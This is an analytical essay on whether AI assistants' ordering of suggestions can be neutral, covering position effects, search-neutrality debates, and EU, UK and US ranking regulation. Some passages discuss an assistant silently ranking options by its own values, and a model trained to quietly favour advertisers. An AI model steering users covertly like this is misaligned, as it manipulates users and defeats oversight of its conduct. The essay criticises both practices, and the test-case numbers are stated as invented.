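Lazar and colleagues criticise existing feeds because a few firms control the attention of billions of people, but they accept that the language-model agents they propose could also give technology companies fine-grained control over users' lives. They also acknowledge that no one has yet shown that language models can model a person's values stably over time. This limitation matters here because input order and a software update easily changed the models' choices in the shopping experiments. A ranking "by worth" might therefore depend on the order in which the model read the items.

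If an assistant doesn't explain its ranking, the user also has nothing to reply to. When a friend says "you'd be happier doing your Spanish", you can tell them that you've had a terrible day, and they may agree that television is the right idea. You can have the same exchange with an assistant only if it has said what it is doing. Lazar and colleagues want recommendations that people can question, so their argument supports an assistant that raises the user's long-term aims openly much more than one that quietly acts on them.

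Silent ranking by worth is therefore hard to defend. If the user would agree with the criterion, the assistant can state it in one sentence. If the user would not agree, the order works only because they don't know about it. The main objection is that constant explanations are tiresome, and Lazar and colleagues admit that people tend to prefer a feed that takes no effort. But a user who feels that way can give permission in advance, for instance by asking the assistant to put Spanish first on weekday evenings without mentioning it each time. The ranking would then be silent but still requested, as long as the user could easily withdraw the instruction.

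## Could any ranking be neutral?

A neutral list could keep an assistant from quietly ranking ways to spend a free evening by its own idea of what is worthwhile, but a list can only be neutral between particular things. Alphabetical order treats good and bad options alike but favours names that begin with A, and sorting by price treats all sellers alike but favours the cheap ones. Each proposed definition of neutrality therefore needs to be checked for what it treats alike and how it affects the people who use the list.

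### A test case with invented numbers

In this invented example, half of users like the series best, then the novel, then the language lesson. Another 30% prefer the novel, then the series, then the lesson. The other 20% prefer the lesson, then the series, then the novel. Everybody looks at first place, half look at second and a quarter look at third, and whether a user looks at second place doesn't affect whether they look at third. Each user picks the option they like best among those they looked at.

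If everybody looked at all three, 50% would pick the series, 30% the novel and 20% the lesson. Suppose the assistant lists the series first, the novel second and the lesson third. Users who like the series best always see it and pick it. Of the 30% who prefer the novel, half see it and half pick the series instead. Of the 20% who prefer the lesson, a quarter see it and the rest pick the series. The series gets 80% of picks, the novel 15% and the lesson 5%, and 70% of users get their favourite.

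When the order is lesson, novel, series, the lesson gets 50% of picks, the novel about 34% and the series about 16%. Only 47.5% of users get their favourite, although nobody's tastes have changed.

Real readers may not look at each place independently. *A Model of Stochastic Choice From Lists* (Ishii, Kovach and Ulku, 2020) describes people who read down to a random depth and choose from what they have seen, so nobody sees third place without seeing second. Then the lesson would get 60% of picks in the second list, but the share of users who get their favourite would still be 47.5%, because that share depends only on how many people look at the place where their own favourite is listed.

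### Relevance to the request

In 2009 Adam Raff, the co-founder of Foundem, called for "search neutrality" in the New York Times. Grimmelmann quotes his definition, that search results should be "comprehensive, impartial and based solely on relevance".

The philosopher Phillips-Brown (2023) generalizes this idea in *Algorithmic neutrality*. A system is neutral only if no value outside its aim affects its results. An agency that must distribute vaccines to save the most lives isn't neutral if it withholds them from provinces run by a rival party. Likewise, a search engine that aims at relevance is neutral only if relevance alone affects the order. In such a search engine, Google's pages and Foundem's compete on the same terms, as Raff wanted.

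Phillips-Brown argues that no search engine can meet this standard. One page might explain in detail how hurricanes form and cover a little-known storm called Hortense, while another explains their formation briefly and covers Hurricane Katrina. The first page has more information and the second covers the more popular topic. Both qualities count toward relevance, but the idea of relevance doesn't determine how much each should count, so something else has to set the weights.

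One reply is that the searcher's purpose sets the weights. A priest once asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. Two people could type the priest's question into a search engine, one curious about Sutton's character and the other about why robbing banks pays better than robbing grocery stores, and they would need different results. Phillips-Brown grants that some purposes may settle the order. But a child who has just heard of hurricanes and wants to know more has no purpose definite enough to settle it. Someone who asks "What should I do tonight?" usually doesn't either.

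A ranking comes much closer to neutral when the user states a criterion. Sorting flights by price treats airlines alike, leaves out the assistant's own preferences, and openly favours cheap flights. Price is a single number, so nobody has to decide how to weigh several factors against each other. If the user asks for "something fun", the assistant must still decide whether a gripping novel is more fun than a silly series. Even sorting by price doesn't settle which of two flights to list first when they cost the same.

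Relevance may also be the wrong aim. Phillips-Brown recalls that in December 2016, Google's top result for "did the Holocaust happen?" was a neo-Nazi page denying it. Google explained that its algorithms calculate relevance to the query, and a page that answers a question falsely is still relevant. A search engine that aims only at relevance can't push such a page down without failing by its own standard, but one that also aims at credibility can.

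### The sceptics and their critics

In a summary of his chapter *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* (2011), Grimmelmann writes that he found eight possible meanings of search neutrality and that none of them works. He argues that equal treatment of websites makes no sense, because people use search engines to tell websites apart. Relevance, in the sense of satisfying users, is too vague for regulators to enforce. Requiring search engines to return only objectively "good" results would let regulators decide what users may see.

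Grimmelmann argues that all of these share a difficulty, because a regulator needs an objective standard but search always involves guessing what different users want. He expects spammers to welcome a uniform, fully public algorithm, and poor websites to complain of bias whenever better ones outrank them.

Google has described its own systems as both subjective and objective. Grimmelmann's *Speech Engines* notes that a Google lawyer called the company's evaluation of websites "entirely subjective" in 2006. In 2012, when Germany's former first lady, Bettina Wulff, objected to the search suggestions that appeared beside her name, the company attributed them to "several objective factors".

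The legal scholar Goldman goes further than Grimmelmann in *Search Engine Bias and the Demise of Search Engine Utopianism*. He accepts that search engines skew their results, as any media company does, but argues that this is a benefit because it comes from shaping the results to suit users. His argument is weakest where a skew benefits the search engine but not its users, which the sceptics accept can happen. Grimmelmann, quoted in a summary of his chapter on the blog The Technium, calls the disclosure of commercial ties "a standard, sensible policy response" and adds that disclosure isn't a neutrality principle.

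The legal scholar Frank Pasquale made one of the main arguments on the other side in testimony to the US House of Representatives. Search companies had asked Congress to require neutral treatment from telephone and cable companies, and he argued that similar duties should extend further, including to some search operations. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but the comparison is limited because a search engine can't put every site first in the way that a telephone company can carry every call.

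Another reply is that search companies keep their ranking formulas secret, so the owner of a site that drops in the results can't tell whether better sites outranked it or the company deliberately demoted it. Even if perfect neutrality is impossible, outsiders have good reason to want to know which happened.

Readers' expectations also matter. *The Consequences of Search Bias* (2015), a law review article that favours regulating Google, describes a runner who searches for trail running shoes and expects to find every relevant site, without any tampering. If most people read a results page that way, a company that quietly favours its own shop misleads them, whatever philosophers conclude about relevance. Manne and Wright object that this debate skips the prior question of whether search bias reflects a market failure or does enough harm to justify regulation.

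Even if no ranking is neutral, a ranking can still be criticized for bias. Phillips-Brown distinguishes two ways that values other than relevance can affect a ranking. They can complement relevance by deciding between pages that relevance leaves unranked, which is unavoidable. They can also override it by putting a less relevant page above a more relevant one, which a search engine can avoid.

Suppose again that, for the user's evening, the series scores 9 for rest and 2 for learning, and the lesson scores 2 and 9. Either can reasonably come first, depending on the weights. Now add a rerun the user has seen twice, which scores 4 for rest and 1 for learning. The series beats it on both, so no weighting of rest and learning can justify putting the rerun first. If the assistant regularly does so, and its maker owns the rerun, the user has a complaint that doesn't depend on any idea of perfect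 relevance. This answers the sceptics only when one option is better on both measures, which is not true of most pairs of evening activities.

### Lotteries and the alphabet

When relevance doesn't settle the order, the assistant could shuffle the three suggestions for each user. Each suggestion would then have the same chance of every place, so shuffling is neutral between them before the order is drawn.

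Shuffling doesn't produce neutral results. In the test case, it gives the series about 44% of picks, the novel 35% and the lesson 22%, compared with 50%, 30% and 20% if everybody read everything. The position effect remains, and the series loses picks because shuffling gives it no more attention than the less popular options. Only 58% of users get their favourite, fewer than with the fixed list that starts with the series.

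Phillips-Brown raises a deeper problem, which is that a lottery is random only among the things it draws from. For example, a news outlet might choose one candidate to interview from two Democrats and four Republicans. If it draws from the six names, each candidate has the same chance, but a Republican gets the interview two times out of three. If it draws the party first, the parties have equal chances, but each Democrat has a one-in-four chance and each Republican only one in eight. The outlet can't give equal chances to both the candidates and the parties.

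An assistant that orders its suggestions at random still has to choose what to randomize. Suppose it has three series, a novel and a lesson to suggest. If it shuffles all five, a series comes first 60% of the time. If it first picks a type of activity at random, a series comes first a third of the time. Both methods are random, but a company that prefers one result can get it by choosing the method that produces it.

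The assistant can't bend a fixed outside rule, such as alphabetical order, and anyone can check it. The rule is neutral between the assistant's preferences, but it favors the same option every time. Businesses once chose names like AAA Locksmiths to come first in the telephone directory. In the test case, alphabetical order is language lesson, novel, series, which is the worst of the six possible orders for users.

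Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *A model of choice from lists*, show that even an arbitrary order can influence choice. They asked 131 students to imagine editing a law journal with seven arbitrarily numbered papers to choose from and time to read only three. About 79% of the students would have read the first paper, 14% the fifth, and 34% the last.

If seven job candidates are listed alphabetically and the fifth is the best, an employer who samples like these students will probably never read that application. If two more candidates join the end of the list, the fifth is now in the middle, where people seem more likely to look, and may get the job. Rubinstein and Salant suggest this could happen if the pattern extends to longer lists, which they didn't test. But the example shows how an alphabetical rule can make one person's chances depend on other people's surnames.

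### Sharing out attention

Three options can get equal attention over a series of lists, but not within a single list. Joachims, one of the researchers behind the Cornell eye-tracking study, and Ashudeep Singh developed this idea in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (2018). One of their definitions of fairness gives groups of items attention in proportion to their merit. In the same year, Biega, Gummadi and Weikum proposed in *Equity of Attention* that a platform should track the attention each item gets over many rankings, so that the total matches its relevance.

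The reason is that a tiny gap in merit can produce a large gap in attention. If the series appeals to 21% of users and the novel to 20%, a list sorted by appeal always puts the series first, which in the test case gives it twice the attention.

Equal attention for every option gives the same result as shuffling. Attention in proportion to merit works out differently. Suppose merit means the share of users who like an option best. Users look at 1.75 places each on average, so the series should get 0.875 of those looks, the novel 0.525 and the lesson 0.35. The assistant can achieve this by using three lists:

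- series, novel, lesson for 75% of users
- lesson, series, novel for about 13%
- novel, series, lesson for about 12%

The series then gets about 69% of picks, the novel 20% and the lesson 11%, and 66.5% of users get their favourite. Attention now matches popularity, but the picks still don't, because the series is everybody else's second choice and so also gets picks from users who missed their favourite.

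This approach fits some lists better than others. Hotel owners and job applicants have an interest in being seen, and a platform could owe them a fair share of attention. A user who loves languages gains nothing when the lesson gets its fair share of attention, and under this scheme looks at it only 35% of the time. The platform also needs a measure of merit that earlier rankings haven't distorted, which rules out past picks.

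### Alternating between sides

Some researchers want rankings on contested questions to balance viewpoints. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval*, built an automatic score for this. It measures how mixed the views are in the first few results, then in progressively longer lists from the top, and gives early places more weight because people look at them more. The score runs from 0 for the most balanced order of a given set of pages to 1 for the most one-sided.

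Ziems and colleagues generated debate questions on 1,364 disputed topics from Wikipedia. For a sample of these questions, they had GPT-3.5 Turbo write articles from "each side of the issue". In an experiment, their score helped predict which way participants' opinions shifted, as long as they clicked at least one result, so it measures something real. But even the most balanced list has to put one side first, and neither the score nor the alternating lists in the search experiments can determine which side that should be.

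The method also assumes that questions have two sides. That works for capitalism versus socialism, but a question with four serious answers would have to be reduced to a scale between two of them. Some questions shouldn't be treated as two-sided at all. A strictly alternating list for the Holocaust query would put a denial page first or second. An assistant using this rule would have to decide which questions are open, and people who disagree about the answer to a question will often disagree about whether it is open.

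The free evening has no sides in this sense. If the assistant treats rest and learning as the two sides, it has two options for rest and one for learning, so the lesson gets a better place on average than it would in a random draw among all three.

### Choosing as if you had read everything

Under the remaining definition, which addresses influence directly, a ranking is neutral if people choose what they would have chosen after examining every option. In the test case, putting each user's favourite first achieves this. Everybody looks at first place and so picks their favourite, which splits the picks 50%, 30% and 20%.

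Goldman relied on something like this when he argued that personalised search would end the winner-take-all effect of top placement. His argument works only if the assistant knows each user's tastes. Suppose the assistant puts its guess at each user's favourite first, and that when it guesses wrong, the real favourite is equally likely to be second or third. It then has to be right more than 52% of the time to serve more users than a fixed list with the series first. That isn't a high bar, but an assistant that learns tastes from past picks is learning partly from the order of past lists, because that order influenced the picks.

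The table compares the rules in the test case.

| Rule | Picks for series / novel / lesson | Users who get their favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody reads everything | 50 / 30 / 20 | 100% |
| Each user's favourite first | 50 / 30 / 20 | 100% |
| Series, novel, lesson for everyone | 80 / 15 / 5 | 70% |
| Attention in proportion to popularity | about 69 / 20 / 11 | 66.5% |
| Three lists, each for a third of users | about 50 / 30 / 20 | 61% |
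| Random order | about 44 / 35 / 22 | 58% |
| Alphabetical order | about 16 / 34 / 50 | 47.5% |

The fifth rule uses the same three lists as the scheme for sharing attention, but shows each list to a third of users. Each option is picked almost exactly as often as it would be if everyone had read everything, because the users who move away from it are replaced by about as many who move to it. Yet 39% of users don't get their favourite, and someone who checked only the totals would conclude that the order had no influence.

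Mistakes that cancel out across people might be acceptable in an election, since the total decides who wins. But when someone who wanted to read a novel ends up spending the evening on something else, a stranger's opposite mistake doesn't help them.

A ranking rule can therefore do well on one of fairness to options, fidelity to users and absence of influence, and badly on another. Shuffling is the fairest to the options, but it serves users worse than putting the most popular option first. The popular list serves more users than any other fixed order, but it raises the series 30 points above its share under full attention. Putting each user's favourite first does well on fidelity and absence of influence, but the assistant may not know what that favourite is.

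Full examination is also a weaker standard than it seems. Rubinstein and Salant study people who choose the same option from a list whether they consider it whole or split it in two, choose from each half, and then choose between the two winners. They prove that anyone who chooses this way behaves as if they had graded every option and picked the best, using list position only to break ties.

A person who takes the first option that is good enough, or the last one if none is, passes this test. Their choices fit someone who grades options only as acceptable or unacceptable and doesn't mind which acceptable one they get. But the same choices also fit someone who would love the novel but stopped reading the list at an acceptable series. Only the second person is worse off because of the order, and we can't tell from the choices alone which person made them.

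In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel ask what an observer can say about a person's welfare when irrelevant features of a situation, such as the order of a list, change what the person chooses. Their basic rule is cautious: one option counts as better than another only if the person never picks the second when the first is available, whatever those features are.

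If a user picks the series when it comes first and the novel when that comes first, the rule leaves the two unranked, so neither order clearly wrongs the user. But the rule also can't rank the lesson above the series for a language lover who misses the lesson in third place, because that user has picked the series while a lesson was available. Bernheim and Rangel let the observer set aside choices that rest on a mistake, such as failing to notice an option, and the lesson then ranks above the series. It is hard to decide which choices were mistakes, though, and a company could be tempted to set aside the ones that don't suit it.

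### Options the assistant leaves out

All of these definitions assume the list is already fixed. If the assistant drops the lesson and suggests only the series and the novel, it can still shuffle them, put them in alphabetical order, divide attention equally between them or show each user the one they prefer first. The 20% of users who wanted the lesson can't get it under any of these rules.

The problem is just as serious when nobody notices that an option is missing. Suppose 40% of users in each group would rather go for a walk with a friend than do any of the three. Putting each user's favourite of the three first looks perfect in the table, but only 60% of users do what they would most like.

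Leaving an option out has the same effect as ranking it where nobody looks. A site that lists hotels in one town could correct this by occasionally rotating every hotel onto the first page. An assistant suggesting what to do this evening cannot do the same, because no complete list of activities exists and giving them all an equal chance would produce terrible suggestions. Grimmelmann's objection to equality is strongest here, because an assistant that left nothing out would be useless.

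Rubinstein and Salant point out that options come to mind in some order even when nobody presents them. Someone without an assistant may think of television first and stop there. A list that includes the lesson, even in third place, broadens the choice compared with that person's, but distorts it compared with the choice of someone who had read everything. Whether an assistant has influenced a user depends on which of these is the baseline, and there is a strong case that the user's own habits are the realistic one.

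The assistant can at least limit its claim to the options it considered. A user who reads "the cheapest flights on this site" can see that other sites exist, but "the best things to do tonight" doesn't specify where the options came from, so the user may assume that the assistant has considered far more than it has.

### Procedure or outcome

Some of these definitions concern procedures and others concern outcomes. A lottery, alphabetical order or a ban on favouring one's own products can be called neutral because of what it ignores. Under the full examination standard, a list can be called neutral because of what happens when users read it. A ballot lottery meets the procedural standard but gives one candidate the whole advantage of first place, whereas rotating the order between precincts comes closer to a neutral outcome.

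An example from Phillips-Brown shows why judging a ranking requires looking at both the reasons for its weights and their effects. Imagine a search company that gives popularity a heavy weight because that makes the calculation cheaper, and suppose that Black-owned businesses tend to be less popular than white-owned ones. Whether saving money is a legitimate reason for this choice is a separate question from its effect, which is to push Black-owned businesses down the ranking. If a light weight had been cheaper, the company would have had the same reason, but the effect would have been the opposite.

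The best argument for using "neutral" only for ranking procedures is that an auditor can check a procedure by looking at what went into the order, without knowing what users would have picked after reading everything. A claim of neutrality still has to specify what the procedure is neutral between, as in "neutral between sellers" or "neutral between these five hotels", so that it is definite enough that it could turn out to be false.

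The company also needs to measure the outcome, because a neutral procedure doesn't excuse a large position effect it knows about. In the test case, a list sorted honestly by popularity gives the lesson a quarter of the picks it would get if everyone read to the end. A company that finds this effect can shorten the descriptions, ask users what they are in the mood for, or accept the effect and say so.

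Many assistants introduce suggestions with a phrase like "in no particular order". This describes how the order was produced, and with current models it is often wrong. If a model writes the series first nearly every time, the order follows a pattern, even if nobody chose it. To make the phrase true, the company would have to shuffle the suggestions after the model has written them. Judging by the test case, a random order is fair to the options but worse for users than an honest guess at what they would like.

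## What have laws and companies required of rankings?

Neutrality is hard to define in general, but regulators have had to define it for particular lists. Some of their rules restrict what may influence the order. Others let the company choose the order but require it to explain the ranking or label paid placements. The oldest of these rules concern the screens on which travel agents looked up flights.

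### Airline screens

In the early 1980s, American travel agents booked flights through computer reservation systems, and airlines owned the largest of them. Before 1984, these systems listed their owners' flights first, according to *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. GAO later testified that agents were more likely to book flights near the top, so the owners sold more tickets.

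*United Air Lines*, a 1985 appeals court ruling, describes how the owner of a flight reservation system could do this. The screen showed only eight flights, so the owner could adjust the display to push a rival's more convenient flight onto the next screen, which appeared only if the agent pressed a button. The agent might not press it if the customer didn't seem to mind the exact departure time. The court said the advantage would seem small but was apparently worth millions of dollars in extra revenue.

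The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated US airlines, banned biased displays in airline reservation systems from November 1984, and a court upheld its rules. GAO found that the rules reduced the extra revenue that the systems' owners earned. The board also required non-discriminatory booking fees, and United and American complied by setting uniform fees. As a side effect, some airlines paid less, but others faced increases of up to 264% on United's system and 600% on American's.

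Even with unbiased screens, the owners kept earning substantial extra revenue. The US Department of Transportation attributed this to a "halo effect", in which travel agents favoured the airline that supplied their system because they did regular business with it. If that is right, the order of flights was only part of the owners' influence. But revenue figures alone can't rule out a subtler bias in the display.

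A dispute in the 1990s showed how such a bias could arise. The Federal Register (1997), the US government's official journal, mentions a complaint about Galileo, which ran United's old system. Galileo had changed how it displayed "single-plane" flights, allegedly to the benefit of its main owners, including United. A rule like this can favour an airline without naming it, if that airline flies more of the routes the rule ranks higher.

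The Department of Transportation ended the US rules in 2004, after twenty years. By then the American airlines had sold their stakes in the systems, so the original motive for bias was weaker. The law firm Sheppard Mullin pointed out that the change also removed the ban on biased displays.

The European Union's first code for reservation systems, from 1989, warned that discrimination in the display of flights could harm airlines, travel agents and ultimately consumers. Its successor, *Regulation (EC) No 80/2009 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), is still in force. It requires reservation systems to provide a neutral and comprehensive main display and bars them from ranking flights by anything "directly or indirectly relating to carrier identity".

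The annex to Regulation (EC) No 80/2009 gives travel agents two ways to rank flights. They can rank them by fare, or list non-stop flights by departure time and then all other flights by total journey time. If they rank by price, the price must include all unavoidable taxes and fees, so an airline can't move up by hiding a charge.

This is probably the closest any law has come to a neutral order, and it works because the list is unusually simple. The number of flights between two cities on a given day is limited, and price, departure time and journey time are all numbers. Even so, the regulation allows two orders, and an agent can use another display if the customer has expressed a preference that requires it.

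The code might apply to an AI assistant that books flights through one of these systems, because the company behind it could count as a "subscriber", a business that uses a system under contract to make bookings for clients. The company would then have to use the neutral display by default. But the main display has to be comprehensive, and an assistant that names only two flights isn't showing a comprehensive display. A user who says "cheap, and no early starts" has also stated a preference, which allows the assistant to depart from the standard order. The code would therefore seem to restrict an assistant most when the user has stated few preferences.

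### Choice screens

In 2009, Microsoft settled a European competition case by promising to offer Windows users a choice of web browsers. Its "browser ballot" appeared in early 2010. It listed the five leading browsers first, in random order, and users had to scroll to see the rest.

Rob Weir, an engineer at IBM, tested the shuffle in Internet Explorer and found that it put Microsoft's own browser in last place out of five about half the time. A fair shuffle would have put it there a fifth of the time. Microsoft had shuffled the browsers by sorting them with random comparisons, and it soon replaced this method.

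The mistake is easy to make because each step looks fair. Suppose a program starts with the series, the novel and the language lesson, in that order, and flips a coin whenever it compares two of them. It first flips to decide whether to swap the series and the novel. It then compares the lesson with whichever is second and, if the lesson wins, with whichever is first. The lesson therefore stays last half the time and comes first only a quarter of the time. A correct shuffle would pick the first item at random from all three, then the second from the remaining two.

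The bias probably hurt Microsoft, so people had little reason to suspect it was deliberate. The list had only five items and a published rule, but finding the cause still took an outsider with access to the code. In 2013 the European Commission fined Microsoft €561 million for a more basic failure, a software update that left out the ballot for more than 15 million users.

Google also had to decide which search engines could appear on its choice screen for Android phones. From 2020, search companies had to bid for places in an auction. Google dropped the auction in 2021 and listed the five most popular search engines in random order, with up to seven others in random order below them. The five most popular therefore always get the better places.

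The UK has also been considering a choice screen for search. Responding to the proposal, the consumer organisation Which? (2026) supported eligibility criteria that would let in a broad range of search providers. Eligibility matters because randomising the order doesn't help providers left off the screen.

### Google and its own services

The European Commission's 2017 *Google Shopping* decision concerned self-preferencing, in which a platform places its own products or services above those of rivals. Google showed its own price-comparison service in a prominent box at the top of the results, while its ranking formulas demoted competing services. The Commission found that the highest-ranked rival appeared on average only on the fourth page of results, and it fined Google €2.42 billion.

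The Commission's case relied partly on a position effect. It reported that moving the top search result to third place cut its clicks by about half, a drop that the result's relevance could not entirely explain. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024, but said that a dominant company doesn't break competition law every time it favours its own products. The Commission had to show that this conduct was abusive in this market.

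The Digital Markets Act (DMA) removed much of that burden. Article 6(5) bans large platforms that the European Commission has designated as "gatekeepers" from ranking their own services more favourably than similar services from others. In July 2026, the Commission found that Google had broken this rule. It fined Google €890 million in total, with €460 million for search and the rest for restrictions in Google's app store (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026).

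The European Commission's decision, *Case DMA.100193* (2026), covers services ranging from flights and hotels to translation and games. According to PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services*, a trade press account of the full text, Google breaks the rule if it shows its own service that is separate from web search, if third parties offer similar services that also appear in the results, and if Google treats its own more favourably.

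The Commission interpreted each part broadly. A rival service can be "similar" even if users wouldn't treat it as a substitute, and the Commission didn't have to show that anyone had lost business. Ranking includes every form of relative prominence, such as how often a service appears, how much information it gets, whether it has pictures, and what users can do with it on the page. The law therefore covers salience as well as position, in the terms used for hotels and e-books.

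Google had responded to the earlier case by letting rival comparison services bid for places in its shopping box. According to PPC Land, Google's own service competes in the same auctions. But nearly all the advertisements link directly to shops rather than to comparison sites. The Commission also rejected the idea that rivals get equal treatment if they must become Google's business partners to get equal prominence, which in its view turns them into suppliers of Google's service.

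The Commission let Google choose between giving similar services the same prominence as its own and removing the extra prominence from its own. Engadget's *Google will 'degrade' Search in Europe to avoid EU fines* describes Google's plan, announced in September 2026 and reported by Reuters. One specialised search engine would get a highlighted place at the top, followed by two others with less detail. A carousel of individual hotels, airlines or restaurants would appear below them, without features such as live prices.

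Google complains that this plan favours intermediaries over local businesses and makes search worse. It says its earlier changes cut free direct-booking traffic to European businesses by 30%, but that is its own figure, and it has an interest in showing that the law does harm. Still, the objection has some merit, because a hotel that wants direct bookings could lose them to a booking site that gets the top place.

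The new layout also leaves the order of rivals to Google's algorithm. On the day of the decision, rail, airline and hotel groups welcomed the finding in CER's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026) but said that how compliance would work in practice remained unresolved.

### AI answers under the Digital Markets Act

The July decision doesn't cover AI Overviews (the generated summaries above Google's search results) or AI Mode (Google's conversational version of search). The Commission says only that it will continue to discuss Google's proposals for applying the decision's principles to them.

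The law's wording could cover more, because its definition of ranking names virtual assistants and includes cases where a service presents only one result, as an assistant may. However, the ban on self-preferencing applies only to services that the Commission has designated. Google's eight designated services include Search, Maps and YouTube, but not its Gemini assistant.

So far, the European Commission has mostly treated AI assistants as competitors that need help. It faulted Google for excluding chatbots with search functions from a scheme for sharing search data, according to its own explanation of the scheme. *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026), an article by the London law firm Macfarlanes, reports that the final measures of July 2026 include such chatbots and also open up Android to rival assistants. Google has appealed against both measures, neither of which affects the order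 in which a rival assistant lists its suggestions.

### Fair ranking in the UK

In June 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) imposed a "fair ranking" requirement on Google through its *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*. The requirement covers ordinary search results, the results inside Google's AI answer features (AI Overviews and AI Mode), and the position of ordinary results relative to these features.

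Google must rank results by "objective and non-discriminatory criteria". It can't consider whether a website advertises with Google, has another commercial arrangement with it, has opted out of its AI features or has enforced its legal rights against it. Google must also judge its own products by the same criteria as other companies' equivalents. An exemption of up to six months lets it test new features.

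The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* give relevance, quality and the user's context as examples of acceptable criteria. They don't specify how much each should count, so a ranking that weighted popularity heavily could satisfy the requirement as long as Google applied the same weight to everyone.

Press Gazette's *CMA says Google rankings must be fairer and more transparent* (2026) reports that the Professional Publishers Association is disappointed that the CMA will judge Google's processes and not the resulting rankings, because a change that looks neutral on paper can still push trusted journalism down. Google says its rankings are already fair and transparent. The CMA's approach is easier to enforce because nobody has to decide where each website belongs, but a publisher can lose most of its readers without Google breaking the rule.

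The complaints process offers only limited help. Google must tell the CMA if at least 50 publishers report harm within 30 business days of a major change. A complaint doesn't count if it is only about one publisher's place relative to another's or about the stated purpose of the change.

The UK rule is narrower than the European one on boxes and pictures. It covers whether Google places a feature such as its flights box fairly among the other results, but not the feature's design, even if the box contains only Google's data. The European decision treats the box's filters and pictures as part of the ranking.

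It is also unclear how much of an AI answer the rule covers. If AI Overviews links to three hotel sites, the order of those links seems to be covered. The CMA also regulates the "presentation" of results, but it hasn't explained in its notes whether that includes describing one hotel warmly and the next one flatly. In the e-book experiment, that kind of description had far more influence than position.

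### Explaining the order

Other European rules require companies to explain their rankings but don't dictate the order. Since 2020, online marketplaces and search engines have had to tell businesses the main parameters that determine their rankings, and why those matter more than others. They must also say whether a business can pay to influence its place. A 2019 directive requires marketplaces to give consumers a similar explanation, in a section they can reach directly from the results. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. The largest platforms must also offer at least one option that isn't based on profiling the user.

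None of these duties requires companies to publish their ranking formulas, and a company can meet them with a general description. A description such as "relevance, price and customer reviews" may be accurate, but it doesn't let a seller predict its rank or a shopper tell whether two closely ranked options are really different.

The UK rule requires Google to give 30 business days' notice of a change that websites can respond to, and 15 for other significant changes that it can explain. Google can withhold details that would help people manipulate the results. It must disclose the objective of a change, but not the signals it uses to measure that objective. If Google decided to reward first-hand hotel reviews, it would have to say so, but it wouldn't have to say how it recognises them. Withholding the signals seems sensible for preventing spam, but it also makes it harder to check that Google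 is doing what it says.

These duties fit some AI recommendations better than others. An assistant that lists products from many shops resembles a marketplace or a product search, and the consumer rules define ranking as the prominence given to products, whatever technology presents them. The rules don't cover a suggestion to spend the evening reading a novel, because nobody is offering anything for sale.

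### Paid placement

Rules on paid placement mostly concern disclosure. In the EU, failing to clearly disclose that someone paid for a higher place in search results is always an unfair commercial practice. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission has told search companies since 2002 that they should distinguish paid results from ordinary ones. Its 2013 guidance extended this to voice search, where companies should disclose paid results aloud.

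Neither rule limits how high a paid result can go. The UK and EU rules on Google also differ on paid results. The CMA's rules exclude them completely, including how much of the page they take up. The Commission's decision covers Google's box of product advertisements because it treats the box as a separate comparison service.

Labels also rely on buyers to act on them. The e-book experiment suggests this may not work well when the assistant is also making the sales pitch.

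| Rule | What it requires of the order | State in late 2026 | Does it reach AI answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US airline rules | No bias toward any airline | Ended in 2004 | No |
| EU airline code | One of two fixed orders by default | In force | Perhaps, for flight bookings through reservation systems |
| Digital Markets Act, Article 6(5) | No favouring of a gatekeeper's own services | Google is changing its results | Under discussion for Google Search |
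| UK fair ranking rule | The same objective criteria for every website | Google has until 17 December to comply, according to the CMA's *Fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) | Yes, within Google Search |
| EU duties to explain rankings | Nothing | In force, though the Commission has proposed repealing the main duty to businesses | Probably for product listings |
| EU ban on hidden paid ranking | Nothing, as long as the company discloses payment | In force | Probably for product searches |

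### What AI companies promise

Most of what people know about how an assistant orders its suggestions comes from the company that makes it. When OpenAI added shopping results to ChatGPT in April 2025, it explained on its help page that the companies supplying the data largely determined the order of shops selling a particular product, and that OpenAI didn't reorder them by price or delivery terms. A user could easily have assumed that ChatGPT put the best offer first.

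In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside ChatGPT and charged the seller a small fee. OpenAI said that product results were unsponsored and ranked purely on relevance, and that products with Instant Checkout got no preference. But it said in the same announcement that when several shops sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they offered Instant Checkout, along with price, availability, quality and whether the shop was the main seller.

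So the partnership couldn't move one pair of headphones above another, but it could affect which shop sold them. OpenAI justified this by saying it improved the experience for users, who may well prefer a quicker purchase. It also earned OpenAI a fee. Users can't tell from the list which reason mattered, and OpenAI didn't say in the announcement how much weight the factor had compared with price.

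OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for American users on its free and cheapest paid plans. It said the advertisements would be labelled, would appear separately below the answer, and would not influence it. Google also sells labelled advertisements within its AI search features.

Anthropic took the opposite position the following month, saying that Claude would remain free of advertising. It promised that advertisers would not influence Claude's answers and that Claude would not include product placements users hadn't asked for. It still planned to let Claude handle purchases for users who wanted that. It also said that it would explain its reasons if it changed this policy.

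A company that refuses to sell advertisements has one less motive to steer users, but none of these promises addresses a model's tendency to favour whichever option it read about first.

Outsiders can check some of these claims. Anyone can see whether an advertisement is labeled and whether it appears below the answer. To test whether joining a checkout scheme affects a shop's rank, an auditor could find shops that sell the same item at the same price and record their order before and after one of them joins. The auditor would have to repeat each request many times.

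The promise that advertising doesn't influence answers is harder to test. An auditor could ask the same questions on a plan with advertisements and on one without, but the answers might differ because the plans use different models. Identical answers wouldn't prove that the promise was kept either, because a company could use the same model on both plans and train it to slightly favor the kinds of products that advertisers sell. Checking for that would require access to the training goals and instructions, which companies don't have to publish.

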